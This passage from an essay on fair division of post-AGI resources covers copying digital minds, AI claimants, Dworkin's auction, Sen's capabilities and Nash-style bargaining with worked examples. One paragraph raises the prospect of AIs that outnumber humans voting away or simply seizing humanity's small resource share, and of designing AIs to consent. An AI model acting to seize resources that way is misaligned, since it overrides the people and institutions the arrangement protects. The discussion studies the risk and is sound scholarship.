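| Shares in the fund | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Each other resident | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Ada, and each copy | $100,000 | $50,000 | About $100 |
| Ada and her copies together | $100,000 | $50.05 million | $100,000 |
| Their votes | 1 of 1,000 | 1,001 of 2,000 | 1 of 1,000, shared |

Under the per-head rule, Ada's group gets just over half the money and a majority of the votes, which it could use to change the rule. She also has reason to keep making copies. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, another one pays for itself until there are 100,000 claimants and each gets $1,000. After the first 4,000 copies, a share would no longer cover the $20,000 a year that some residents need for food and housing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, predict that a universal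 basic income would likewise fall below what a human needs to survive, toward what a digital mind needs.

Equal division is therefore much more vulnerable to Hubinger's objection about multiplying adherents than the commenter who defended it acknowledged. Raising a voter takes about twenty years, but software can copy itself in minutes, so a group could still multiply its adherents even if superintelligence arrives soon.

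The per-lineage rule completely protects the other 999 residents. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a version of it for voting, in which people who copy themselves would have to share their voting power with the copies. The rule harms the copies, who didn't ask to exist and can't live on $100 a year. If each copy is a person, Ada has created 1,000 destitute people, and the rule only keeps the public from having to support them. It is also unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one, though it becomes difficult to treat Ada and her copies as one person after they have led separate lives for a year.

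Dividing by lineage also works badly for ordinary families. If each couple's two shares pass to their children, an only child gets both, while each of six siblings gets a third of a share, a sixth as much. A drafter could reasonably give each newborn a full share but make copies divide their original's share, because births add claimants slowly. Shulman and Bostrom justify treating the cases differently by arguing that people would accept limits on human births too if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

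They also mention a bond, which would fix the worst fault of the per-lineage rule. Before creating someone, the creator would have to set aside enough to support them. If Ada needs $30,000 a year for herself, the rest of her $100,000 share would support 70 copies at $1,000 each, and the settlement would forbid the other 930.

### AIs as claimants

An AI that isn't a copy of anyone belongs to no lineage, so under the per-lineage rule it gets nothing. Giving every new AI a founding share would bring back the per-head problem, because a company could produce thousands of slightly different models and collect for each. A bond works here too, since it makes whoever creates the AI pay for its share.

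Whether an AI should have a share depends on whether its interests matter for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and however they came to exist. On that principle, a faithful digital copy of Ada has the same moral status as Ada. An AI with a very different mind might matter more or less than a person.

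Equal status wouldn't settle how much each claimant should get, because needs differ. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A rule that maximized the total amount of life would then leave humans nothing, because the same energy would support 120 times as much life in digital minds. Reserving everything for humans would be just as extreme if the AIs could suffer or flourish.

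They favour a compromise in which humans get 0.01 percent of resources and the rest goes to digital minds, which get far more well-being from the same amount. Someone who cares only about total well-being loses almost nothing, and they think ordinary people might find the compromise at least 90 percent as good as humans getting everything. The table uses Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies and assumes that each has as many stars as ours, which overstates the total because most galaxies are smaller.

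| Living humanity's portion | Stars for each of 8.2 billion people |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | About 1 trillion |
| 10 percent | About 100 billion |
| 0.01 percent | About 100 million |
| A quadrillionth per person | About 8 million |

The share in every row is more than enough for anyone who wants a long and comfortable life, so such people would lose very little if AIs were counted as claimants. People who care about how the universe as a whole turns out would lose a lot, because under the compromise humans would decide how to use only one part in 10,000 of it.

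The compromise also has to last. AIs that outnumber humans could vote to take back the 0.01 percent, or take it without a vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but they worry about designing minds to consent. They warn elsewhere that consent does little to protect an AI whose makers engineered it to agree. Such an AI's approval of its small share also doesn't show that the share is fair.

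## Measuring equal shares when resources and wants differ

A drafter who has listed the claimants and promised them equal shares still has to decide what makes two shares equal. The simplest method is to divide every resource into identical pieces, so that everyone gets the same share of the Sun's output, the same acreage on Mars and the same fraction of every galaxy. But people want different things, so everyone would receive a lot that they don't much want.

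Suppose only Ana and Ben are dividing 10 units of energy near Earth and 10 units of matter in distant galaxies. Ana plans to stay near Earth, so she values each unit of energy at 3 and each unit of matter at 1. Ben wants to found a settlement far away, so he values each unit of energy at 1 and each unit of matter at 2.

| Division | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical pieces, 5 units of each resource per person | 20 | 15 |
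| All near energy to Ana, all distant matter to Ben | 30 | 20 |

Ana and Ben both do better in the second row, so giving them identical pieces wastes value. Their numbers are on separate scales, but this conclusion doesn't depend on comparing her 30 with his 20. With billions of claimants and thousands of resources, however, no official could work out an allocation like the second row's by asking people what they want.

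### The envy test and Dworkin's auction

In a 1981 article on equality of resources, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island fairly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, they agree that a division is fair only if it passes the envy test, meaning that no survivor would rather have another's bundle of resources than their own. The economist Duncan Foley had used the same test in 1967. In 1974 Hal Varian called a division fair if it passes the test and is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

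A division is envy-free if u_i(x_i) ≥ u_i(x_j) for every pair of people i and j, where x_i is person i's bundle and u_i(x) is the value i puts on bundle x. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) points out that each of n people then gets at least 1/n of the total value by their own reckoning. When values add up, the n bundles together are worth the total to you, so if no other bundle is worth more to you than yours, yours must be worth at least 1/n of that total.

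Identical shares pass the envy test, since nobody prefers a bundle exactly like their own. Trading the whole island for wine and giving everyone the same number of bottles would also pass, although a teetotaller would have good reason to object. Dworkin therefore thought the envy test too weak by itself and added an auction. Each survivor gets the same number of tokens. An auctioneer divides the resources into lots and announces a price for each, and the survivors say which they would buy. The auctioneer then adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

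Ana and Ben each get 100 tokens, and the auctioneer starts by pricing near energy at 4 tokens a unit and distant matter at 16. At these prices, both want to spend everything on near energy. Together they ask for 50 units, but there are only 10, so the auctioneer raises its price and lowers the price of distant matter. When both resources cost 10 tokens a unit, Ana still prefers near energy, but Ben now gets more for his money from distant matter. Each can afford all 10 units of the resource they want, which gives the allocation in the second row of the table. Each values the other's bundle at 10, less than their own, so neither envies the other.

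In what economists call a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, each resource has a price, everyone has the same budget, and each person gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Together, the bundles use up exactly what there is. The division is envy-free because anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. In *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen give the example of two food banks that use an artificial currency to divide a donation.

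Ana and Ben could also have reached the same division by starting with identical pieces and swapping 5 units for 5. Identical pieces waste value only if people can't exchange them. (Whether holders should be free to keep selling their shares later is a separate choice.) *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a short sketch on a forum, proposes identical shares that people can rent to each other. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, roughly 2,000 times the energy that all of humanity uses now, and set a rent for it. A company whose solar panels collect more than its owner's share would have to rent shares from other people.

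### What equal budgets guarantee

An identical piece of everything always costs one budget, so nobody does worse in the auction than with identical pieces. But the gains can be very uneven. Suppose Ben valued near energy at 3 instead of 1. Near energy would then settle at 12 tokens a unit and distant matter at 8. Ana would buy 8⅓ units of near energy, worth 25 to her, and Ben would get everything else, also worth 25 to him. Identical pieces would have given Ben 25 anyway, so the whole gain goes to Ana.

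A rival method, the egalitarian rule, gives everyone the same fraction of the value they would get from owning everything. In the original case, Ana gets 75 percent of her maximum and Ben gets 67 percent, so the egalitarian rule would move about 0.77 units of near energy from her to him. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, defend equal budgets against this rule. One of their criteria is that changing your bid on something you receive neither before nor after the change should not affect the division. Under the egalitarian rule, Ana could appear less satisfied than she is by overstating her value for distant matter as 1.3, and would then give up only 0.3 units of near energy. With equal budgets, the same lie changes nothing. For values that add up like these, the equal-budget division also maximizes the product of everyone's values, which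 bargaining theory calls the Nash product.

Auction prices can measure equal shares only if the bidders have equal budgets. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* considers a principle that entitles everyone on Earth to an equal share of the monetary value of its natural resources. Unlike prices in an equal-budget auction, today's prices reflect today's distribution of wealth. If Ana had 300 tokens and Ben had 100, a unit of near energy would sell for 30 tokens and a unit of distant matter for 10, because the richer bidder wants near energy. A drafter who used those prices to measure equal shares would count one unit of near energy as equal to three units of distant matter, even though a unit of each would cost the same if the budgets were equal.

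### Wants that are soon met and wants that are not

Ana and Ben always value another unit as much as the last one, and they gain because they prefer different resources. Much larger gains are possible when a small share of the resources satisfies one party. Suppose Carla and Dev have to divide the Milky Way and 999 other galaxies. Carla wants the Milky Way to be a pleasant place to live. Half of it would give her 80 percent of everything she wants, all of it would give her 100 percent, and the other galaxies would add nothing. Dev wants as many happy people as possible, so every galaxy adds the same value for him.

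If they cut everything in half, Carla gets 80 percent of what she wants and Dev gets 50 percent. In an auction, Carla would spend all her tokens on the Milky Way and get everything she wants, while Dev would buy the rest and get 99.9 percent of what he wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the same bargain on a larger scale, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and a small group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, get every other galaxy within reach.

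If 99 of 100 claimants were like Carla, Dev's one percent of the tokens would still buy 999 of 1,000 galaxies. Nobody would envy him, so the division would count as equal under the envy test, but Dev alone would decide how nearly all of the universe turns out. Anyone who thinks equality includes an equal say over the future should reject this division, or at least require Dev to pay more.

People like Carla may also be rarer than they seem. Forethought gives several examples of selfish wants that have no limit. Somebody might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies like coins, or want a bigger galactic art installation than a rival has. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward the wants that take longest to satisfy, so someone with modest wants now could have unlimited ones later. Those wants don't have to be generous. Billionaires give away about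 $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would yield at a 5 percent return.

Two people with unlimited wants usually have less to offer each other. If both want to fill the same galaxies with temples, but to different gods, trading with each other won't help much, and each would gain more by trading with an environmentalist who wants something else. But a person who values only bliss and one who mainly values wisdom might together create a society that is both blissful and wise.

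Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a more striking exception. Each member of a large group values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone in the group values. Acting separately, they all spend everything on simulations. If they agree to spend everything on the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as they could buy alone, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards. Dworkin's auction wouldn't produce this outcome without a binding agreement, because any single bidder does better by buying simulations while the others pay for the shared good.

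### Bidders who do not know what they will want

Carla's purchase suits her only while her wants stay the same. If she came to share Dev's view after 300 years, she would much prefer his 999 galaxies to her one, and the division would fail the envy test. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes on Dworkin, raises the same problem about survivors whose tastes change after the auction. Dworkin applied the test to what people have over time, which lets someone who works harder own more at a given moment, but he made no adjustment for people's preferences. On a strict reading, Carla has no complaint, which seems harsh when nobody at the auction could have known what a galaxy would be good for.

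*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a Forethought article from March 2026, warns that people may commit themselves to hugely consequential terms before they are wise enough to do so. It suggests requiring them to show they understand a deal and capping the fraction of future resources anyone can stake. It also argues that some deals must be made early or not at all, because they work like insurance and nobody can insure against a result that is already known.

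By Ord's figures, delaying an auction of distant galaxies would lose almost nothing. A drafter could therefore guarantee everyone's tokens now, before bargaining positions change, auction the solar system's resources as people need them, and leave most galaxies for later rounds.

### Things that cannot be cut up

When resources can be divided finely, prices that clear the market exist under very general conditions. Such prices may not exist for something indivisible, such as a single holy city. If Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each and both would spend them all on the city, it has two buyers at any price up to 100 and none at any higher price.

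If Ana has 101 tokens and Ben has 99, a price of 100 for the city works because only Ana can afford it. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) and Babaioff and colleagues both study equilibria with budgets that aren't exactly equal. Making budgets slightly unequal solves the mathematical problem much better than the moral one, because a two-token difference decides who owns the city, and Ben will certainly envy Ana.

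Compensation works better if the parties also have something divisible to trade. Ana names an amount, and Ben chooses whether to take the city and give her that amount or leave her the city and receive that amount from her. She has good reason to name an amount that would leave her content either way. People with plenty of sunlight to trade should be able to settle many disputes this way, though probably not if they would refuse any amount of compensation.

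### Unequal needs

Two years before Dworkin's article, Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) raised a deeper objection. It responded to John Rawls, who measured people's advantage by "primary goods" such as income, liberties and opportunities. Sen considered a disabled person who has the same goods as everybody else but can do less with them. Rawls's rule gives this person nothing extra. Utilitarianism, which maximizes the sum of well-being, could even give him less if somebody else gets more pleasure from each dollar. A rule that equalizes happiness would help him if he were miserable, but not if he had a cheerful disposition.

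Sen concluded that people should be equal in their basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, eat properly and take part in the life of their community. He thought that measuring only goods overlooks widespread differences in health, climate, working conditions and body size. *Amartya Sen*, an account of his work, calls this the conversion problem and extends it to resource-based theories in general. It also applies to the auction, because a paralysed bidder with 100 tokens has to spend some of them on things that others get free.

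Dworkin's reply distinguishes two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, and people should live with the result. Brute luck is all other luck, including being born blind. Insurance turns brute luck into option luck, because people can choose whether to buy it, but nobody can insure against a condition they already have. Dworkin therefore asked how much cover the average person would buy if everyone faced the same risk. He proposed collecting the premium for that cover as a tax and paying the insured amount to people who have the condition.

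Suppose 1,000 people each start with 100 tokens, and 20 of them have a disability that costs 60 tokens to overcome. If the average person would insure against the full cost, everyone pays 1.2 tokens and each of the 20 receives 60. After meeting their extra costs, they have 98.8 tokens left, the same as everybody else. If the average person would buy only 30 tokens of cover, everyone pays 0.6 tokens, and the 20 end up with 69.4 tokens each while the others have 99.4.

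Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2022) raises two objections to the insurance scheme, that nobody actually chose this insurance and that average cover may be too low. Andrew Williams, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, defends the scheme as a way to limit the cost of redress. Some limit is necessary, because compensating for a few conditions could use up every token in the auction and still leave the person worse off than others. The economist John Roemer raised a more technical objection in 1985, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He showed that no scheme within Dworkin's framework can meet four mild requirements at once: it leaves no way to make everyone better off, extra resources never hurt anybody, people with the same preferences and abilities get the same, and the scheme never harms those it is meant to help.

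Sen admitted that his alternative requires somebody to decide how much mobility counts against nutrition or company, and that the answer will vary between cultures. A drafter can avoid most of that by paying for a short list of basic capabilities first and then auctioning what is left with equal budgets. How much this matters depends on the size of the shares. A lifetime of care could use up the $76,000 that each person would get from an equal split of today's real assets, but it would take almost none of a nine-billionth share of the Sun.

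## Calculating what a bargain by power would give

Dworkin's auction starts with somebody giving everyone an equal number of tokens. If nobody has the authority to do that, the people who hold AI, land and weapons will have to negotiate with everyone else, and the result will depend on what each side would have without a deal. Economists use formulas called bargaining solutions to predict which of the possible divisions the parties would agree on. The formulas need few inputs, so a drafter can use them to estimate how far a bargain by power would depart from equal shares, and why.

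### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. He described each possible deal by its utility to each person, measured by the gambles that person would accept. For example, if someone is indifferent between a sure 40 units and a coin toss for 0 or 100, then for them the utility of 40 units is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100. A person's fallback is their utility if the talks fail, and the two fallbacks together are the disagreement point.

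Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, gives the four conditions that Nash's solution has to meet:

- Pareto optimality: the deal is Pareto efficient, so no possible gain goes to waste.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the actual deal, because the new numbers describe the same preferences.
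- Contraction independence: if some of the deals that the parties passed over become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is a party's utility under the deal and d is its fallback.

To prove this, we measure utilities from the fallbacks and rescale them so that the deal with the largest product gives each party 1. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a deal, and 1 each otherwise, would have a product larger than 1. If every deal adding up to 2 or less were available, the situation would be symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would together require 1 each. By contraction independence, the choice stays the same when we remove the deals that aren't actually available.

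In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small possessions. At the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 by his own valuation and Jack gains 5 by his, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 3, and the product would drop to 42. The calculation doesn't require deciding whether Bill's 12 is more than Jack's 5, since the two scales are separate.

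Nash meant this as a prediction about rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's tastes. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also treat their theory as a prediction, and write in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that it has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. Nash also assumed that neither person can affect the other without consent, which is false if one of them has an army. The formula still works for any given disagreement point, but an armed party can use threats to shift that point.

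Without the symmetry condition, the other three allow parties to have unequal bargaining power. The weighted Nash solution maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Equal weights give the original solution.

### Fallbacks and weights

In a hypothetical society of 100 people, one person owns the AI. If everyone agrees on a division, they have 120 units of resources to share. If they don't, conflict leaves the owner with 40 units and the other 99 people with 5 between them. Agreement therefore adds a surplus of 75 units. For now, the example assumes that the 99 bargain as a single bloc and that each side values each additional unit as much as the last.

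Moving one small unit from the others to the owner raises the logarithm of the weighted product by w₁ / (x₁ − d₁) and lowers it by w₂ / (x₂ − d₂), where x is what a side receives. At the maximum these two are equal, so the gains are in the same proportion as the weights. With T as the total, each side gets

xᵢ = dᵢ + wᵢ × (T − d₁ − d₂)

which is its fallback plus its weight times the surplus. Equal weights give the owner 40 + 37.5 = 77.5 units and the others 5 + 37.5 = 42.5. If the owner's weight is 0.8, she gets 40 + 60 = 100 and the others get 5 + 15 = 20.

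Power therefore affects the division in two ways, through the bargaining weights and through what conflict would leave each party. Even with equal weights, the owner gets about 180 times as much as each of the others, entirely because conflict would hurt the others more and because 99 people count as one party. The final division doesn't show whether the weights or the threat of conflict produced it. Equal weights would also give the owner 100 units and the others 20 if conflict left the owner with 80 and the others with none. In that case, a drafter who improved the negotiating procedure, with equal speaking time and good lawyers for everyone, would be correcting weights that were already equal.

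Which route matters more depends on the size of the surplus. If the total grew to 1,200 units and the fallbacks stayed the same, equal weights would give the owner 617.5 and the others 582.5, which is nearly even, while a weight of 0.8 would still give the owner 964. But AGI would probably raise its owner's fallback too. Suppose she could win a conflict while losing little, keeping 115 of the 120 units and leaving the others with nothing. The surplus would then be only 5 units, and equal weights would give the other 99 people 2.5 between them. If Restrepo is right that a strike would not hurt the owners of compute, the others' leverage after AGI would come mainly from their ability to make conflict damaging for the owners. The division therefore depends heavily on whether Drago and Laine's prediction about drones and surveillance is correct.

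### Patience as a source of weight

Without an explanation, the weights only describe who did better. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) explains them by modelling the haggling. Two players take turns proposing how to split a pie. The other player can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make a counter-offer in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor, δ₁ for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2, so a patient player has a δ close to 1.

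Each proposer offers just enough to make refusing pointless. If player 1 keeps x when proposing and player 2 keeps y, then 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

and the players agree at once, without any actual delay. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears. Binmore and colleagues show that player 1's share then tends to ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ is the rate at which a player discounts the future.

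The owner's weight of 0.8 could therefore mean that the others are four times as impatient. If she discounts the future at 2 percent a year and they discount it at 8 percent, she gets 81 percent of the surplus if she makes the first of a series of yearly offers, 79 percent if they make it, and 80 percent if offers follow each other quickly. Such a difference is easy to imagine after AGI. According to Ord's figures, someone who wants distant galaxies loses almost nothing by waiting a century. A family without wages or savings needs food this month.

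The result depends on how the model represents losses from delay. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount in every round. If player 1 loses even slightly less per round than player 2, player 1 gets the whole pie. If player 1 loses slightly more, player 1 gets only a slice equal to what player 2 loses in one round. So the link between patience and power is solid, but the theory isn't precise enough to justify reporting a party's weight to two decimal places.

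### Which failure counts

In models like Rubinstein's, the choice of disagreement point depends on how the parties fear the talks could fail. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a version in which impatience drives people to agree with one in which they fear that the talks will break down. Both lead to the Nash solution, but the disagreement point is what people get while they are still talking in the first version and what they get after a breakdown in the second.

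The split of 77.5 and 42.5 in the example is right if conflict might start by accident or miscalculation while the talks drag on. Suppose instead that there is no such risk, that neither side gets anything during the talks, and that the owner could choose to start a conflict and keep 40. If both sides are equally patient, each would get 60. The others needn't believe a threat of conflict from the owner, because she would be giving up 60 to get 40. If conflict would leave her with 70, they would have to match that, which would leave them with 50. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), *An outside option experiment*, this account predicted laboratory bargains well compared with the usual method of treating whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as the fallback.

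In practice the owner would probably have an income during the talks, because existing property law would stay in force. If she received 80 units and the others 20 for as long as they failed to agree, and both sides were equally patient, they would settle on 90 for her and 30 for the others. Someone estimating the result of a real negotiation should therefore find out what each party would live on during the talks, as well as who would win a war.

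### Why poverty makes people settle for less

So far, each side has valued every unit equally. People usually care more about a unit when they have few. A common way to represent this is logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of a person's resources is worth the same to them. The Nash solution with equal weights then maximizes

ln(x₁ / 40) × ln(x₂ / 5)

and gives the owner about 86 units and the others about 34. They lose more than 8 units compared with the linear case, although their weight hasn't changed.

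Suppose the two sides were about to settle at the old figures of 77.5 and 42.5. Either side could hold out for one more unit, at some risk that the talks collapse. With logarithmic utility, the owner would accept a risk of up to 1.9 percent, but the others would accept only 1.1 percent, because a collapse would cut them from 42.5 units to 5. She can therefore push harder. At the Nash solution, both sides would accept the same maximum risk, about 1.5 percent.

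The others settle for less because they have more to fear from conflict, not because they are more timid. Both sides have the same utility function, and they would split the 120 units evenly if conflict would leave them equally well off. A secure reserve is therefore worth more to poor people than the linear formula implies. If conflict would leave the others with 15 units instead of 5, they would get 5 more units from the deal in the linear case, but about 10 more in the logarithmic case.

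Differences in attitude to risk have a similar effect. Kıbrıs works through an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the country's tariff on imports from the Union. When both are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution sets the tariff halfway between the extremes. When the country becomes averse to risk, the tariff drops to a third of the maximum. The economists Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved more generally in 1981 that in two-party bargaining, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

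This gives people a reason to hide their fear. If the 99 could convince the owner that they valued every unit equally while she remained openly cautious, they would get about 48 units instead of 34. If both sides bluffed successfully, the split would return to 77.5 for the owner and 42.5 for the 99. But hunger is hard to hide, and an owner with good enough AI might know the others' tolerance for risk better than they do.

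### One bloc or 99 people

The largest change in the example comes from changing who bargains. Suppose all 100 people bargain individually with equal weights, and any of them can veto the deal. The surplus of 75 then splits 100 ways, or 0.75 units each. The owner gets 40.75 units, and the others get 5 + 99 × 0.75 = 79.25, or about 0.8 each. With logarithmic utility the owner would still get only about 42, so the choice of bargaining units matters far more here than attitudes to risk.

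The 99 would lose 36.75 units by merging into a single bloc. This is odd, because people usually form unions to become stronger. John Harsanyi pointed out the paradox in 1977. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, explains that people who merge trade many "rights to talk", or chances to make a proposal, for one. In the three-person economy he studies, two players who merge each lose about 1 percent if every bloc is equally likely to propose, but gain nearly 3 percent if a bloc's chance of proposing is proportional to its size.

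Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, show that a few reasonable conditions lead to a family of solutions in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is zero or more. The conditions don't determine α. In the example, α = 0 gives the bloc result, α = 1 gives the individual one, and α = 0.5 gives the owner about 47 units and the others 73. None of these solutions gives the smaller group more than half the surplus, so an owner's weight of 0.8 would have to come from something like patience. A group's power could also depend on how its members bargain among themselves. Yoo and Sethi (2024), in *Group Bargaining*, studied this with a model of two countries negotiating a treaty.

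A drafter could easily choose countries as the bargaining parties out of habit. If countries bargained over post-AGI resources with equal weights, as they vote in the International Seabed Authority's assembly, and each divided its gains equally among its citizens, a citizen of Nauru would gain more than 100,000 times as much as a citizen of India.

Giving each person a veto is also a very strong assumption, because in reality the owner could make a deal with some of the 99 and leave out the rest. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's theory to cover such deals. In its solution, the parties still maximize the product of their gains over their individual fallbacks, but only among divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. A group's threat to leave changes the result only if the division would otherwise give its members too little to keep them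 in.

Suppose the owner and any 49 of the others could get 110 units without the remaining 50 people, and could share them as they liked. The 50 people left out can then claim at most 10 units between them, or 0.2 each. The owner could leave out anyone, so this limit applies to all 99 of the others. They therefore get 19.8 units in total and she gets 100.2, almost exactly what she got with a weight of 0.8, even though all 100 people have equal weights here.

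In this situation a union helps. If the 99 can bind themselves not to make separate deals, the bargaining is again between two blocs and they get 42.5 units, more than twice as much as they would get separately. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, also conclude, in general terms, that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining but can in other settings. So people should bargain separately if they are indispensable and together if the other side can replace them. After AGI most people would be replaceable. But the union would be hard to hold together, because each member's share is only 0.43 units and the owner could easily offer a few of them more to defect.

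With three or more parties, there may be no deal that keeps everyone in. Vohra and Ray describe three countries that all benefit when any of them cuts pollution. Cooperation by all three is best overall, but a country that leaves still benefits from the cuts the other two make. If the countries are identical, each could get about 3.50 units by leaving. Keeping all three in would therefore take 10.49 units, but full cooperation yields only 10.39, so one country leaves and the other two keep cooperating.

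### Other bargaining solutions

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's four conditions. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with a monotonicity condition, under which a party never ends up worse off when the possibilities expand and the other party's best case stays the same. The resulting solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could make without pushing the other below its fallback.

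The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, the most either side could get is 100, and the best even deal gives each side 75, which is also the Nash solution. An invention then lets the owner have 100 while the others have 70. Every earlier deal is still possible, but the product of the two sides' gains is now largest at 100 and 70, so the others lose 5 units because of the invention. If the new possibilities lie on a straight line between that deal and one that gives the others 100 and the owner nothing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 77, so both gain from the invention. This is a serious advantage for a division meant to survive enormous economic growth.

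The egalitarian solution, which Kalai described in 1977, gives everyone an equal gain over their fallback. Bogomolnaia and Moulin use "egalitarian" for a different rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with zero fallbacks. Kalai's egalitarian solution has the strongest monotonicity property of the three, since adding possible outcomes never leaves anyone worse off. However, it requires a common scale for comparing people's gains, and the choice of scale can change the result completely.

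A simpler method is to maximize the sum of the parties' utilities, perhaps with weights. The table applies all four methods to the 120 units, treating the 99 as one bloc and listing the owner's amount first.

| Method | Every unit valued equally | Logarithmic utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash, equal weights | 77.5 and 42.5 | 86 and 34 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 77.5 and 42.5 | 84 and 36 |
| Egalitarian | 77.5 and 42.5 | 107 and 13 |
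| Sum, equal weights | Any division | 60 and 60 |
| Sum, owner's weight 0.51 | 120 and 0 | 61 and 59 |

With logarithmic utility, the egalitarian solution is the harshest to the 99, despite its name. Equal gains in utility then mean equal percentage gains in resources, so both sides multiply their fallbacks by 2⅔, and the deal keeps the eight-to-one ratio that conflict would have produced.

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities is unstable when utility is linear. The owner gets everything with a weight of 0.51 and nothing with a weight of 0.49. The method also ignores fallbacks, so one side may do better by refusing the deal. If each side must get at least its fallback, the owner's share still jumps from 40 units at a weight of 0.49 to 115 at 0.51. Logarithmic utility removes the jump, but nobody knows how much a person would value a second galaxy, so it is risky to use a method that depends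 so heavily on the shape of people's utility.

### When bargaining gives equal budgets

The Nash solution also connects bargaining to the auction, because the equal-budget division maximizes the same product when all fallbacks are zero, weights are equal and a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its parts. If a person values their whole bundle at V and one more unit of some resource at v, giving them a little more of that resource raises the product of everyone's values in proportion to v / V. The resource therefore goes to whoever has the highest v / V for it. If that highest v / V is used as the resource's price, each person's bundle costs exactly 1, because the values of its parts add up to V and each is divided by V. Everyone has then spent the same budget, and nobody could have bought more value with it.

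For Ana and Ben, who divided near energy and distant matter, the product is 30 × 20 = 600 in the equal-budget division and 20 × 15 = 300 when they get identical pieces. In the equal-budget division, both resources have a price of 0.1 and each person buys 10 units. Unequal weights work like unequal budgets, so if Ana has 300 tokens and Ben has 100, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

The same formula can therefore produce equal shares or a division by leverage, depending on the inputs a drafter chooses. In the example, if everyone's fallback is zero and all 100 people bargain separately with equal weight, each person, including the owner, gets 1.2 units. Using the conflict outcome as the disagreement point raises the owner's share to 40.75 units, and then treating the other 99 people as one party nearly doubles it.

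## Replacing the conflict outcome with a fair baseline

In the society of 100 people with 120 units to share, the owner of the AI gets 77.5 units because conflict would leave her with 40 and the other 99 people with 5 in total. She needn't have produced anything to gain that advantage. The bargaining formulas treat a fallback the same whether it comes from owning an army or from skill.

### Threats as a source of income

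Nash's 1950 paper takes the disagreement point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties choose it. Each side first commits itself to a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the surplus as in the 1950 paper. This commitment makes a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the side that made it.

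Suppose the owner could threaten a harsher war that would leave her with 37 units instead of 40 and the others with nothing instead of 5. With equal weights, she would then get 78.5 units from the deal instead of 77.5. The others could also threaten to sabotage her data centres. If a war with sabotage would leave her with 30 units and them with 2, they would get 46 units from the deal instead of 42.5.

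With equal weights, and when each side values every unit equally, a side gains from making a threat whenever the other side would lose more than it would if the threat were carried out. If the owner's weight is 0.8, she gains even from threats that would make her lose nearly four times as much as the others. Each side therefore has a reason to spend resources on weapons that it hopes never to use. If both do this equally well, the split doesn't change, and the resources spent on weapons are used up.

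### Two musicians

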